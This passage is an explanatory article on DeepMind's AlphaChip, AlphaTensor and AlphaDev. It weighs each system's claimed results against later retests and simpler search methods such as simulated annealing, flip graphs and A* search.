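- It used 26 processes to generate practice layouts, where Google had used 512, and 8 graphics chips instead of 16.
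- It stopped too early. On the four blocks with published training curves, training ended after 160,000 to 350,000 steps, before the agent had finished learning.
- It used 45- and 12-nanometer manufacturing technologies, while Google's blocks were for 7 nanometers or less, where wires become congested at lower densities.

Goldie and colleagues compare the San Diego group's test of AlphaChip without pre-training to testing a version of AlphaGo that had never seen a game of Go. This goes too far, since the group did train AlphaChip on each test block, much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go from random play. Google had also said in its instructions that results without pre-training were comparable to or better than the published ones, and it released no pre-trained model until 2024. Still, the objections were reasonable, because learning across chips was the method's main claim and nobody outside Google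 had tested it properly.

Nearly everyone in the dispute had a stake in it. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean helped create AlphaChip, and Google rents out TPUs through its cloud service. Cheng and Kahng helped write RePlAce, which the *Nature* paper claimed AlphaChip had beaten. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Goldie and colleagues also point out that Markov had presented *Stronger Baselines* as a separate evaluation without disclosing that he was a coauthor. His review therefore adds little independent evidence, and most of the case against AlphaChip rests on the San Diego tests, which other researchers can rerun.

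### The 2026 retest

In the March 2026 version of the San Diego paper, which passed peer review at a leading chip-design journal, Cheng and colleagues tested the model Google released. They fine-tuned it on three open-source designs (Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool), each in three technologies, including an academic 7-nanometer one. They used 256 processes to generate layouts and trained for twice as long as Google's instructions suggested. They still had 8 graphics chips, but cite a paper by Google researchers that recommends this setup.

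They also improved their annealing program, which now runs 80 searches at once and pauses nine times to replace the rest with copies of the best eight. Its results were similar to or better than those of their 2023 version, with a quarter of the processors.

Commercial software then placed the cells, routed the wires and measured the finished layouts. These are the results for two of the designs at 7 nanometers:

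| Method | BlackParrot: wire (m) | BlackParrot: total lateness (ns) | BlackParrot: hours | Ariane: wire (m) | Ariane: total lateness (ns) | Ariane: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, fine-tuned | 8.88 | 1,449 | 58.3 | 1.01 | 105 | 36.4 |
| Simulated annealing | 7.27 | 425 | 9.8 | 0.89 | 141 | 10.9 |
| RePlAce | 6.72 | 590 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 124 | 0.02 |
| Cadence | 6.10 | 240 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 146 | 0.04 |
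| Human expert | 6.52 | 357 | under 12 | 1.18 | 82 | under 12 |

AlphaChip clearly does worst on BlackParrot, and its results on Ariane are mixed. Across the nine cases, annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven and a better score in six. AlphaChip had less total lateness in five cases according to the paper's main table, though the text gives six. On the two larger designs, human experts did better than AlphaChip overall in five of six cases.

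The lateness figures deserve less weight than the wirelengths because they vary much more from run to run. Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the 7-nanometer Ariane design, and total lateness ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. Wirelength varied by only about 1.5%, so annealing's 13% advantage on that design is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The clearest result is the difference in cost. For the 45-nanometer BlackParrot, AlphaChip took 64 hours on a server with eight graphics chips and five supporting servers, while annealing took 11 hours on one ordinary server. At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues quote, that is about $2,100 for AlphaChip and $36 for annealing.

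They also tested AlphaChip on the one 7-nanometer design Google has made public, its own version of Ariane. AlphaChip scored 0.761 in their run, where lower is better. This beat the 0.787 in Google's reference results, so they were probably running it correctly. Annealing scored 0.750, with 14% less estimated wire than AlphaChip. When they combined four copies of the design into a block with 532 macros, AlphaChip took 189 hours and annealing took 10, and annealing again had a better score and shorter wires. The public files lack the data needed to measure timing for either design.

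### Where the retest supports Google

Some of the new results favor Google, because they show that pre-training mattered. On the 45-nanometer BlackParrot, the fine-tuned model produced a layout with 31% less wire than AlphaChip trained from scratch, and on the 532-macro block, training from scratch failed altogether. Goldie and colleagues were right that the 2023 tests had left out an important step. But in most cases the pre-trained models still did not beat annealing, and on Ariane they took about as long to reach a good layout as the untrained one.

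The missing step also mattered less than it had seemed. Goldie and colleagues had tried grouping the cells without the rough placement on one TPU block, and wirelength fell slightly, from 5,176 to 5,133. In the 2026 tests, removing the rough placement from the newer version of AlphaChip did not worsen the finished layout of the 7-nanometer Ariane either.

The retest may underrate AlphaChip as Google uses it today. Cheng and colleagues wanted to evaluate the method in the *Nature* paper, so their main comparison leaves out DREAMPlace, a better program for placing standard cells that Google now recommends. Google also advises users to pre-train on their own blocks for the best results, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* (2024). Cheng and colleagues tried this with variants of their test designs, but their models did worse than Google's. With MemPool, pre-training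 succeeded on sets of three or four variants and failed on sets of five or seven. A company with many generations of related chips might do better, though outsiders would find the method hard to use.

AlphaChip has inspired much other research on reinforcement learning for floorplanning. In *Expertise Can Be Helpful for Reinforcement Learning-Based Macro Placement*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that academic versions are still unsuited to production because they optimize overly simple scores. They added rules that human designers follow, such as keeping macros near the edge and grouping similar ones, and then adjusted the layouts using timing measurements. On a standard set of test designs, their method reduced total negative slack by an average of 33% compared with the next-best method they tested. Reinforcement learning may therefore have a future in floorplanning even if the original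 AlphaChip did not improve on older methods.

### How much Google's own use proves

The strongest evidence for AlphaChip is that Google kept using it, and for more blocks with each new TPU, even though a bad layout would be expensive. Markov (2024) suggests that Google may have been using an inferior in-house tool on blocks that don't limit a chip's speed, as companies often do with their own products. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, given the billions of dollars that depend on TPUs, and say they took a long time to win the TPU team's trust even after AlphaChip was outperforming human experts.

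Their reply is partly convincing, since chip engineers are very unlikely to have accepted 25 poor layouts to support a research paper. But the evidence shows only that AlphaChip's layouts were good enough to manufacture and that Google preferred them to the alternatives it considered. Google has not published what strong annealing or current commercial software would have produced for the same blocks, so a method that needs less computation might have done as well or better.

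The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Google had trained its model on earlier TPU blocks, which probably resembled the new ones more than they resembled BlackParrot or MemPool. Even Markov accepts that reinforcement learning may help when a company revises the same design several times. But on public designs, the evidence favors simulated annealing and commercial software, and the claim that AlphaChip produces "superhuman" layouts rests on data that only Google can see.

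Google could publish its best AlphaChip results on the San Diego group's open-source designs, which would provide better evidence without revealing any TPU designs. Communications of the ACM asked Google for benchmark results in 2024, but Google did not supply any.

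## How did AlphaZero find faster ways to multiply matrices?

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) introduced AlphaTensor, DeepMind's version of AlphaZero that looks for ways to multiply matrices in fewer steps. Anyone can quickly check a method for multiplying matrices, unlike a chip layout, so nobody disputes that AlphaTensor's methods work. It is less clear how much AlphaZero contributed, because a much simpler kind of search soon matched or beat several of AlphaTensor's results.

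### Seven multiplications instead of eight

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Computers multiply matrices constantly, for instance in graphics, weather simulation and neural networks. Each entry of the product combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second. For two 2×2 matrices A and B, the top-left entry is a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. The method taught in school uses two multiplications for each of the four entries, or eight in total.

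In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Perminov (2026), in *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices*, gives the recipe in this form:

| The seven products | The entries of the result |
|---|---|
| m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ |
| m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁ | c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅ |
| m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) | c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄ |
| m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) | c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆ |
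| m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂ | |
| m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | |
| m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | |

For example, m₃ + m₅ = a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel, which leaves the correct value of c₁₂.

Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions where the school method needs 4, so it doesn't help when the entries are single numbers. It saves work when the entries are themselves large matrices, which a program can arrange by cutting a big matrix into four blocks and treating it as a 2×2 matrix of blocks. Adding two n×n blocks takes n² additions, but multiplying them the school way takes n³ multiplications, so for large blocks, avoiding one block multiplication saves more work than the extra additions create.

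The program can then cut up the blocks in the same way. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, ten rounds reduce the number of multiplications from 8¹⁰, about 1.07 billion, to 7¹⁰, about 282 million. In general, a recipe that multiplies n×n matrices with R multiplications can multiply larger N×N matrices in roughly N^(logₙ R) steps. The exponent is 3 for the school method and about 2.81 for Strassen's. According to *Lower Bound of 22 for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication over the Integers* (2026), a 3×3 recipe would need 21 multiplications or fewer to beat Strassen's exponent. The best one known needs 23.

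### A recipe as a sum of tensors

AlphaTensor represents these recipes as tensors, here three-dimensional arrays of numbers. The tensor T for matrix multiplication has a 1 at position (i, j, k) if the i-th entry of A times the j-th entry of B is a term in the k-th entry of the result, and a 0 everywhere else. For 2×2 matrices, T has 64 entries, eight of which are 1.

A rank-one tensor is an array built from three lists of numbers, u, v and w. Its entry at (i, j, k) is uᵢ · vⱼ · wₖ. Each multiplication in a recipe corresponds to one rank-one tensor: u gives the combination of entries from A, v gives the combination from B, and w gives the places in the result where the product goes. With the entries in the order 11, 12, 21, 22, Strassen's m₂ is

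u = (0, 0, 1, 1), v = (1, 0, 0, 0), w = (0, 0, 1, −1)

because it multiplies a₂₁ + a₂₂ by b₁₁, then adds the product to c₂₁ and subtracts it from c₂₂. This tensor has four nonzero entries. One of them is right, since a₂₁b₁₁ belongs in c₂₁. The other three are errors, which m₁, m₄ and m₆ cancel.

A recipe is correct exactly when its rank-one tensors add up to T. The rank of T is the smallest number of rank-one tensors that add up to it. For 2×2 matrices the rank is 7, so no recipe can use fewer multiplications than Strassen's. For larger tensors, finding the rank is extremely hard.

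### TensorGame

Fawzi and colleagues turned the search for recipes into a single-player game, TensorGame. The board is an array that starts equal to T. On each move the player chooses u, v and w, and the program subtracts the corresponding rank-one tensor from the board. The game ends when every entry is zero. Each move earns a reward of −1, so the school method scores −8 on the 2×2 game and Strassen's scores −7.

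A player can't judge progress by counting the entries left to clear. Strassen's m₂, played as the first move, removes one of the eight 1s but creates three new nonzero entries, so the board goes from eight nonzero entries to ten, even though this move can begin the shortest possible game. AlphaTensor's value estimate is a better guide because it predicts how many more moves are needed to clear the board.

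Reaching zero proves that the recipe is correct. If R moves bring the board from T to zero, then T is the sum of the R tensors that the player subtracted. For any matrices A and B, each entry of the product is therefore

cₖ = Σ T(i, j, k) · aᵢ · bⱼ = Σ wₖ · (u·a) · (v·b)

The first sum, over all i and j, is the definition of matrix multiplication. The second, over the R moves, is the recipe, where u·a means the combination of A's entries that u describes. The two sums are equal whatever numbers the matrices contain, and also when the entries are blocks, so nobody has to test the recipe on examples. Anyone can verify the recipe by adding up the R tensors and comparing the total with T, which for 4×4 matrices means checking 4,096 entries. This check doesn't rule out a shorter recipe.

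The game also has a move limit, because a weak player might never reach zero. A player who runs out of moves receives a penalty based on an upper bound on the number of moves still needed to reach zero, so running out deliberately is never an advantage.

The rules of TensorGame are as exact as those of chess, and computing the result of a move takes only a subtraction. AlphaTensor could therefore plan using the rules themselves, as AlphaZero does, and did not need a learned model like MuZero's.

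### Planning with 10³³ possible moves

The number of possible moves was a much bigger problem. For 4×4 matrices, u, v and w have 16 entries each. When each entry can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, there are 5⁴⁸ possible moves, or more than 10³³, compared with 361 points on a Go board. Even in arithmetic modulo 2, where every entry is 0 or 1, there are about 280 trillion moves. Fawzi and colleagues made four main additions to AlphaZero.

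The first change was to sample moves. AlphaZero adds a branch to its search tree for every legal move, while AlphaTensor adds branches only for a limited number of moves drawn from its policy. Its network generates each move piece by piece, basing each piece on the ones before it, much as a language model generates a sentence. In the selection rule, P becomes the move's share of the sample. The search also merges branches that subtract the same tensors in a different order, since they lead to the same board. It uses an optimistic value instead of an average one because the researchers wanted one very short game, not a good typical game.

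They also gave the program examples to imitate. Breaking a tensor into rank-one pieces is hard, but adding up random pieces is an easy way to make a tensor with a known solution. AlphaTensor trained on 5 million such examples as well as on its own games. Training on both worked much better than training on either alone, even though random tensors look quite different from those for matrix multiplication. The examples contained no methods devised by people, but using them was still a considerable departure from AlphaZero, which learned only by play.

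AlphaTensor also played in about 100,000 random coordinate systems, or bases. Changing the basis turns T into a different array that represents the same multiplication and has the same rank. A solution in one basis converts easily into a solution in another, so AlphaTensor needed to do well in only one. Using many bases made its games more varied and made it possible to find some recipes whose coefficients in the usual basis fall outside the range from −2 to 2.

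Finally, the researchers designed a new network, a kind of transformer, which is the design behind language models. It reads the three-dimensional board as three flat grids and passes information between them. It ignores the order of rows and columns, since reordering them doesn't change the rank.

A single agent learned all matrix sizes up to 5×5 together, which gave better results than training on one size at a time. Training took a week, with 64 TPU cores updating the network and 1,600 processes playing games.

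### What AlphaTensor found

AlphaTensor's best-known result is for 4×4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, and AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47. According to Fawzi and colleagues, this was the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in about 50 years. The new method lowers the exponent from 2.81 to 2.78.

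The recipe fails in ordinary arithmetic, where all errors must cancel completely. Modulo 2, a recipe can leave errors that are even numbers, because those count as zero. For 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 different recipes with 49 multiplications and none with fewer.

AlphaTensor's most striking result in ordinary arithmetic was for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix. The school method uses 100 multiplications, the previous record was 80, and AlphaTensor's method uses 76. Its exponent is about 2.82, slightly worse than Strassen's, so it sets a record for that shape but isn't a better way to multiply very large matrices. Fawzi and colleagues also set records for more than 70 larger sizes by combining methods for small matrices.

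AlphaTensor found methods for multiplying small skew-symmetric matrices by a list of numbers. In a skew-symmetric matrix, each entry is minus its mirror image across the diagonal. The researchers noticed a pattern in these methods, extended it to matrices of every size, and proved that the general method works. For an n × n matrix, it uses about n²/2 multiplications, while the best earlier method used about n².

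### Rewarding speed on a particular chip

The number of multiplications is only a proxy for speed. Perminov notes that Laderman's 3×3 recipe, which uses 23 multiplications, originally needed 98 additions, and that researchers have since found another 23-multiplication recipe that needs only 55. A recipe's speed also depends on how well a chip can combine its steps.

In a second experiment, Fawzi and colleagues rewarded AlphaTensor for measured speed. The game and its moves stayed the same, but when the agent reached zero, the program turned the recipe into code, ran it on the chip, and subtracted a multiple of the running time from the reward. Each test multiplied two 8,192×8,192 matrices, each cut into 16 blocks, and used the chip's standard method to multiply the blocks.

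The researchers did this for two chips, Nvidia's V100 and Google's TPU v2. *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* (2022), DeepMind's announcement, reports that the resulting recipes were 10–20% faster than the commonly used methods. They were also faster than Strassen's method applied twice. They use the same number of multiplications as that method and more additions, but the compiler could merge their steps more efficiently. Recipes tuned for one chip did less well on the other.

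The program only timed recipes that reached zero, so the agent couldn't gain speed by getting the answer wrong. But the running times were measured on one chip with one compiler, and may not hold for the next version of either.

### What happened to the records

Within days of AlphaTensor's publication, Kauers and Moosbauer announced more ways to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications modulo 2. They also reduced the number of multiplications for 5×5 matrices to 95, beating AlphaTensor's record (*Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, 2022).

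Their method uses no neural network. It starts with a correct recipe, such as the school method, and makes small random changes that keep it correct. If two of its rank-one tensors have the same u, the program can apply a "flip":

u⊗v⊗w + u⊗v′⊗w′ = u⊗(v + v′)⊗w + u⊗v′⊗(w′ − w)

Here u⊗v⊗w means the rank-one tensor built from the lists u, v and w. Multiplying out the right side gives the left side, so the new recipe is also correct. After enough flips, two of the tensors may share two lists instead of one. The program can then merge them into a single tensor, which saves a multiplication. A flip graph is the network of all recipes, linked by these changes, and the search is a random walk through it.

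In *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes* (2025), Moosbauer and Poole restricted the walk to symmetrical recipes and reached 93 multiplications for 5×5 matrices and 153 for 6×6. In *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026), Perminov extended the approach to 680 sizes and improved the records for 207 of them, using a laptop and a desktop computer. Most of these improvements came from a method of combining smaller recipes that the walks had found.

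In 2025 a different kind of program, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, broke the 4×4 record in ordinary arithmetic with a recipe that takes 48 multiplications. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite computer programs. The recipe used complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) removed them in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, and their variant is now the record in the University of Lille's catalog, *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*.

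The method uses fewer multiplications but more additions. The sparsest version in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) has 624 nonzero coefficients, compared with 432 for Strassen's method applied twice.

| Matrices | School method | Before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor (2022) | Latest record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3, ordinary arithmetic | 27 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
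| 4×4, modulo 2 | 64 | 49 | 47 | 47 |
| 4×4, ordinary arithmetic | 64 | 49 | 49 | 48 |
| 4×5 times 5×5, ordinary arithmetic | 100 | 80 | 76 | 76 |

AlphaTensor could not have done better than 23 multiplications for 3×3 matrices. According to Perminov, mathematicians recently proved that 23 is the minimum modulo 2, so it is also the minimum for any recipe with whole-number coefficients, the only kind AlphaTensor looked for. If fractions are allowed, the minimum could still be 21 or 22.

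AlphaTensor's count of 76 multiplications was also still the record in the University of Lille catalog in September 2025, and Perminov's improvements the following June didn't include that matrix size.

Other researchers study how low the exponent can go for arbitrarily large matrices. In 2022 the record was about 2.373, set with methods that Quanta Magazine (2022) described as of purely theoretical interest. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered it slightly to 2.371177. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is at most 9/4. On November 24 it released another proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, along with a version for the proof checker Lean, as Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

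These results concern very large matrices and have almost no bearing on small ones. The November paper also gives a lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for n×n matrices. For 4×4 matrices, that means at least 12, far below 47.

### How much did the game-playing method contribute?

AlphaTensor deserves credit for finding the 47- and 76-multiplication algorithms first. Strassen's record of 49 multiplications for 4×4 matrices had stood since 1969, and Fawzi and colleagues knew of no earlier computer search that could handle matrices of that size. The researchers who later used flip graphs already knew that 47 was possible.

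Still, the flip-graph results show that the problem didn't require a neural network or planning. In *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂*, Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026) ran a random walk on a single graphics chip, starting from the school method. The walk reached 47 multiplications in all ten attempts, taking about 40 seconds on average. Comparing this with AlphaTensor's week of training is somewhat unfair, because AlphaTensor was learning many sizes at once, and Medley and colleagues had a newer chip and settings tuned for the task. Kauers and Moosbauer's program, running on 15 ordinary processor cores, didn't reliably reach 47 within five minutes. But Kauers and Moosbauer had found their own 47-multiplication recipes in 2022, so better hardware can't be the whole explanation.

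The choice of moves probably matters more. Every step of a flip-graph walk gives a complete, correct recipe, so the program only has to shorten it. AlphaTensor builds each recipe from scratch, and a game that ends with even one wrong entry on the board produces no recipe. Careful planning reduces that risk, which flip graphs avoid.

AlphaZero also needed a lot of adapting for this task. Fawzi and colleagues say that their additions substantially improved on a plain AlphaZero agent. Several of these additions, such as the changes of basis, come from the mathematics of tensors rather than from games. A search that makes small random changes and needs little computation also proved very competitive, as simulated annealing did in chip design.

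AlphaTensor's most distinctive advantage may be how easily its goal can be changed. Fawzi and colleagues changed only the reward to make it optimize for speed instead of the number of multiplications. Medley and colleagues still list searching for algorithms that run fast on particular hardware as future work.

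## How did the same method find faster sorting code?

DeepMind announced AlphaDev in June 2023. Mankowitz and colleagues trained this version of AlphaZero to write very short programs for sorting numbers, one processor instruction at a time. LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler project, added code based on the results to its C++ library. The new code is much faster than the old on very short lists. But most of the speedup came from a technique programmers already knew, and a conventional search on a laptop later found equally short programs for three and four numbers within seconds.

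Sorting three numbers matters because programs usually sort a long list by splitting it into shorter and shorter pieces, so the routine for the smallest pieces runs over and over. Mankowitz and colleagues estimate that computers run these routines trillions of times a day.

### Eighteen instructions for three numbers

A processor works on values in registers, a small set of storage slots inside the chip. A sorting program loads numbers from memory into registers, rearranges them, and stores them again. To sort a fixed number of items, AlphaDev mainly uses three kinds of instruction:

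- mov copies a value from one place to another.
- cmp compares two values and records the result in a flag.
- cmov, a conditional move, copies a value only if the flag has a particular setting.

The best human-written programs follow a sorting network, a fixed list of pairs to compare, and swap each pair that is in the wrong order. *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) shows that each compare-and-swap step takes four instructions on an x86 processor, the kind in most PCs: a mov, a cmp and two cmovs. The mov saves a copy of one value because the first cmov overwrites it before the second can use it.

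For three numbers A, B and C, the network compares B with C, then A with C, then A with B. Each step takes four instructions, and loading and storing each number takes two more, which makes 18 in total. The network for four numbers has five steps and takes 28 instructions, and the one for five numbers has nine steps and takes 46.

### AssemblyGame

Mankowitz and colleagues call the task AssemblyGame, after assembly language, the notation for individual processor instructions. The player starts with an empty program and appends one instruction with each move. The state is the program so far, plus the contents of memory and registers after it runs on a set of test inputs. In AlphaDev's network, a transformer processes the program and another part processes the memory and registers.

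The reward combines correctness with speed. After each move, the game runs the program on every test input and compares the output with the correctly sorted list. The inputs cover every possible ordering, including ties, with 13 for three numbers, 75 for four and 541 for five. The programs only compare the numbers with one another, so one that passes every test will sort any numbers correctly. For speed, the game either penalizes each extra instruction or measures how long the program takes to run.

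As in TensorGame, one bad move can spoil an otherwise good game. The researchers simplified the search by ruling out illegal or pointless moves, such as making two comparisons in a row, where the second overwrites the result of the first. AlphaDev plans with the true rules, because running an instruction shows exactly what it does. Training took at most two days, with up to 16 TPU cores updating the network and up to 512 processes playing games.

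Running every test becomes slow for longer lists, since seven numbers have 47,293 orderings. For six to eight numbers, the researchers therefore used fewer test inputs and switched to MuZero, whose learned model made the search faster. The resulting programs were three instructions shorter for six numbers, two for seven and one for eight.

### Why AlphaDev has two value heads

Running time is much harder to measure than correctness because other activity on a computer can slow a program down at random. In training, the researchers took 1,000 measurements across ten machines, each covering 10,000 random inputs. They used the fifth percentile, which is near the fast end of the range, because interference nearly always makes a program slower.

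Measuring the running time of every program in the search tree would take far too long. AlphaDev's network therefore has two separate outputs, called value heads. One predicts the reward for correctness and the other predicts the running time. The search uses the predicted time, so AlphaDev had to measure fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated. Mankowitz and colleagues found that two heads worked substantially better than one when they optimized for measured time. This may be because a single total can't distinguish a fast program that sorts badly from a slow one that sorts well.

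Length was a good enough proxy for running time in programs without branches, which are points where a program jumps to different instructions depending on a comparison. Among such programs for sorting three to seven numbers, the correlation between length and running time was at least 0.98, according to the supplement to Mankowitz and colleagues' paper. The researchers also trained AlphaDev to write variable sorts, which accept lists of different lengths and need branches. In these programs, the correlation was 0.65 for lists of up to three numbers, about zero for up to four, and −0.68 for up to five, so longer programs in the last group tended to be faster. On a problem from a programming competition, AlphaDev's solution had 29 instructions and the human one had 13, but AlphaDev's took 12% less time because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

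### The swap move

AlphaDev's 17-instruction program for three numbers saves its one instruction in the last two steps of the network. By then the program has already put B and C in order, so B ≤ C. The standard steps compute:

smallest = min(A, B, C)

middle = max(min(A, C), B)

largest = max(A, C)

Since B is no larger than C, C can never be the only smallest number, so the program can compute min(A, B) instead of min(A, B, C).

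The standard program finds the smallest number by comparing min(A, C) with B, and it must first save a copy of one of them. AlphaDev's program compares A itself with B. A is still in its own register, so the program doesn't need the copy, which saves an instruction.

The shortcut works only after the first comparison. If A = 3, B = 2 and C = 1, the shortened formulas give 2, 2 and 3, losing the 1 and duplicating the 2. The full program first swaps B and C, so the formulas start from A = 3, B = 1 and C = 2 and correctly give 1, 2 and 3. Ullrich and Hack point out that standard compiler optimizations would not remove the extra copy, because that requires reasoning about what the minimums and maximums mean.

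AlphaDev found a similar shortcut, the copy move, in part of the network for eight numbers. Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, compare the swap and copy moves to AlphaGo's "move 37" against Lee Sedol, which astonished Go players. The comparison is generous, because although the swap move is a neat trick, Ullrich and Hack's search found 5,602 programs for three numbers that are as short as AlphaDev's.

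### AlphaDev's results

| Numbers to sort | Human benchmark (instructions) | AlphaDev (instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 | 18 | 17 |
| Exactly 4 | 28 | 28 |
| Exactly 5 | 46 | 42 |
| Up to 3 | 33 | 21 |
| Up to 4 | 66 | 37 |
| Up to 5 | 115 | 63 |

The savings are larger for the variable sorts because the human benchmarks contain a separate sorting network for each input length. AlphaDev's program for up to four numbers sorts the first three and, if there is a fourth, runs a simplified routine to insert it in the correct position. When Mankowitz and colleagues rewarded shorter measured running times instead of shorter programs, AlphaDev's variable sorts took 4–6% less time than the benchmarks.

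The researchers also tried AlphaDev on other short routines, including one that decodes whole numbers in Protocol Buffers, Google's format for storing and sending data. AlphaDev's version was about three times as fast as the existing one on single values, though the game checked it on only 80 examples. AlphaDev also improved a hashing function, which turns data into a short code for quick lookup. Mankowitz and Michi report that the new version is 30% faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes. It is now in Abseil, an open-source C++ library.

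### Was it the new move or the branch-free code?

Mankowitz and colleagues translated AlphaDev's programs for three, four and five numbers into C++ and compared them with LLVM's old routines. They reported improvements of up to 70% for five numbers and about 1.7% for more than 250,000. A 70% improvement here means 70% less time, so the new code is more than three times as fast. These are the changes in running time for one common type of whole number:

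| Processor | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers | 262,144 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Skylake | −55% | −64% | −71% | −1.0% |
| ARMv8 | −51% | −58% | −61% | −1.7% |
| AMD Zen 2 | −60% | −70% | −70% | no clear change |

LLVM's old routines had branches. A modern processor starts on the next instructions before a comparison finishes, so it has to predict which way a branch will go. When the numbers are in random order, the prediction is often wrong and the processor must discard work. A branch-free program doesn't need these predictions.

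Mankowitz and colleagues credit the speedup to both the branch-free code and the swap move, but the results for four numbers suggest that the swap move contributed very little. AlphaDev saved no instructions in that case, and the LLVM version is an ordinary sorting network without the swap move. That version still cut running time by 58–70%, about as much as the versions for three and five numbers, which do use the move.

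Ullrich and Hack's tests of sorting three numbers support the same conclusion. A simple handwritten program with branches took 27.7 milliseconds to sort their test lists. Another handwritten version, which the compiler turned into 18 branch-free instructions, took 6.6 milliseconds, and AlphaDev's 17-instruction version took 6.7.

The advantage of branch-free code was also already known. *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, 2015) had used sorting networks for the smallest pieces of a larger sort and measured significant speedups. The AlphaDev project deserves some credit for getting the technique into LLVM, whose small sorts had not changed for over a decade.

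The gain on long lists is small and depends on the data. Sorting 262,144 numbers took between 2.8% less time, for larger whole numbers on the AMD chip, and 1.2% more, for decimal numbers on the Intel chip.

### Random program search with a head start

Mankowitz and colleagues also compared AlphaDev with a random search that has no neural network to guide it. Much like simulated annealing in chip design, this search makes changes such as replacing an instruction or swapping two, then gives the program a single score that combines errors and length. The researchers gave it at least as much computing power and time as AlphaDev had.

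The random search never found a program that could sort when it started from an empty one. When it started from a good sorting network instead, it matched the length of AlphaDev's programs for sorting three, four and five numbers, and it needed less computing time. Starting from a correct program made the problem much easier, as it did for the flip-graph searches for matrix multiplication. Good sorting networks have been known for decades, so anyone could have started from one.

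On the variable sorts, AlphaDev found faster programs than the random search did, even when the random search had a head start. AlphaDev examined at most 12 million programs, compared with up to 31 trillion for the random search. But the random search minimized length instead of running time, because timing every change would have been too slow. The researchers timed its programs afterward. For lists of up to five numbers, length was a misleading guide to speed, so some of AlphaDev's advantage probably came from predicting running time rather than from tree search.

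### Shorter and faster rivals

Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that they had proved by brute force that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gives two shorter programs. One has 14 instructions and uses a loop. The other has 15 instructions and no branches, but it uses a small lookup table and kinds of instruction that AlphaDev did not use. The claim is true only for the limited set of instructions that AlphaDev used, as Ullrich and Hack later confirmed.

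Neri also wrote a plain C++ version that compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, and runs faster. In six tests on different processors and compilers, AlphaDev's program took 6–29% longer. Neri does not claim to have invented this version and thinks somebody had very likely written it before.

Ullrich and Hack built a search that finds such programs on an ordinary laptop. It uses A*, a classic method that always extends the most promising partial solution. The search runs each partial program on every ordering of the numbers at once and counts how many different arrangements remain. Three numbers start with six arrangements, and a finished program leaves only one. The search favors partial programs with few arrangements left, drops those with too many, and keeps only one of any group that behaves identically.

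| Numbers to sort | AlphaDev | Random search with a head start | Ullrich and Hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 minutes | 0.4 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 4 | 30 minutes | 0.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| 5 | about 17.5 hours | about 5.8 hours | 11 minutes |

The AlphaDev and random-search times come from DeepMind's own hardware, since Ullrich and Hack could not rerun AlphaDev. Even so, the laptop search was about 100 times as fast on five numbers and thousands of times as fast on three.

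Its programs also ran slightly faster. The best one for three numbers took 13% less time than AlphaDev's when run alone, and 4% less as part of a larger sort. For five numbers, the reduction was 8%. These figures may slightly overstate the improvement, because Ullrich and Hack picked the best of thousands of programs on the same machine they used for testing. Their programs for three numbers all had the same length, but the slowest took almost twice as long as the fastest. Length predicts speed well when some programs have unnecessary instructions, but it doesn't show which of the shortest programs is fastest.

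Ullrich and Hack also showed, through a two-week exhaustive search, that sorting four numbers takes at least 20 instructions, not counting loads and stores. AlphaDev's 28-instruction program matches this minimum, since eight of its instructions are loads and stores. However, the size of their search space implies that they allowed only one spare register, while AlphaDev's program uses two, so a shorter program with more registers may still exist. The same restriction may explain why they give about 33 as the best length for five numbers, when AlphaDev's program has 32 instructions without loads and stores.

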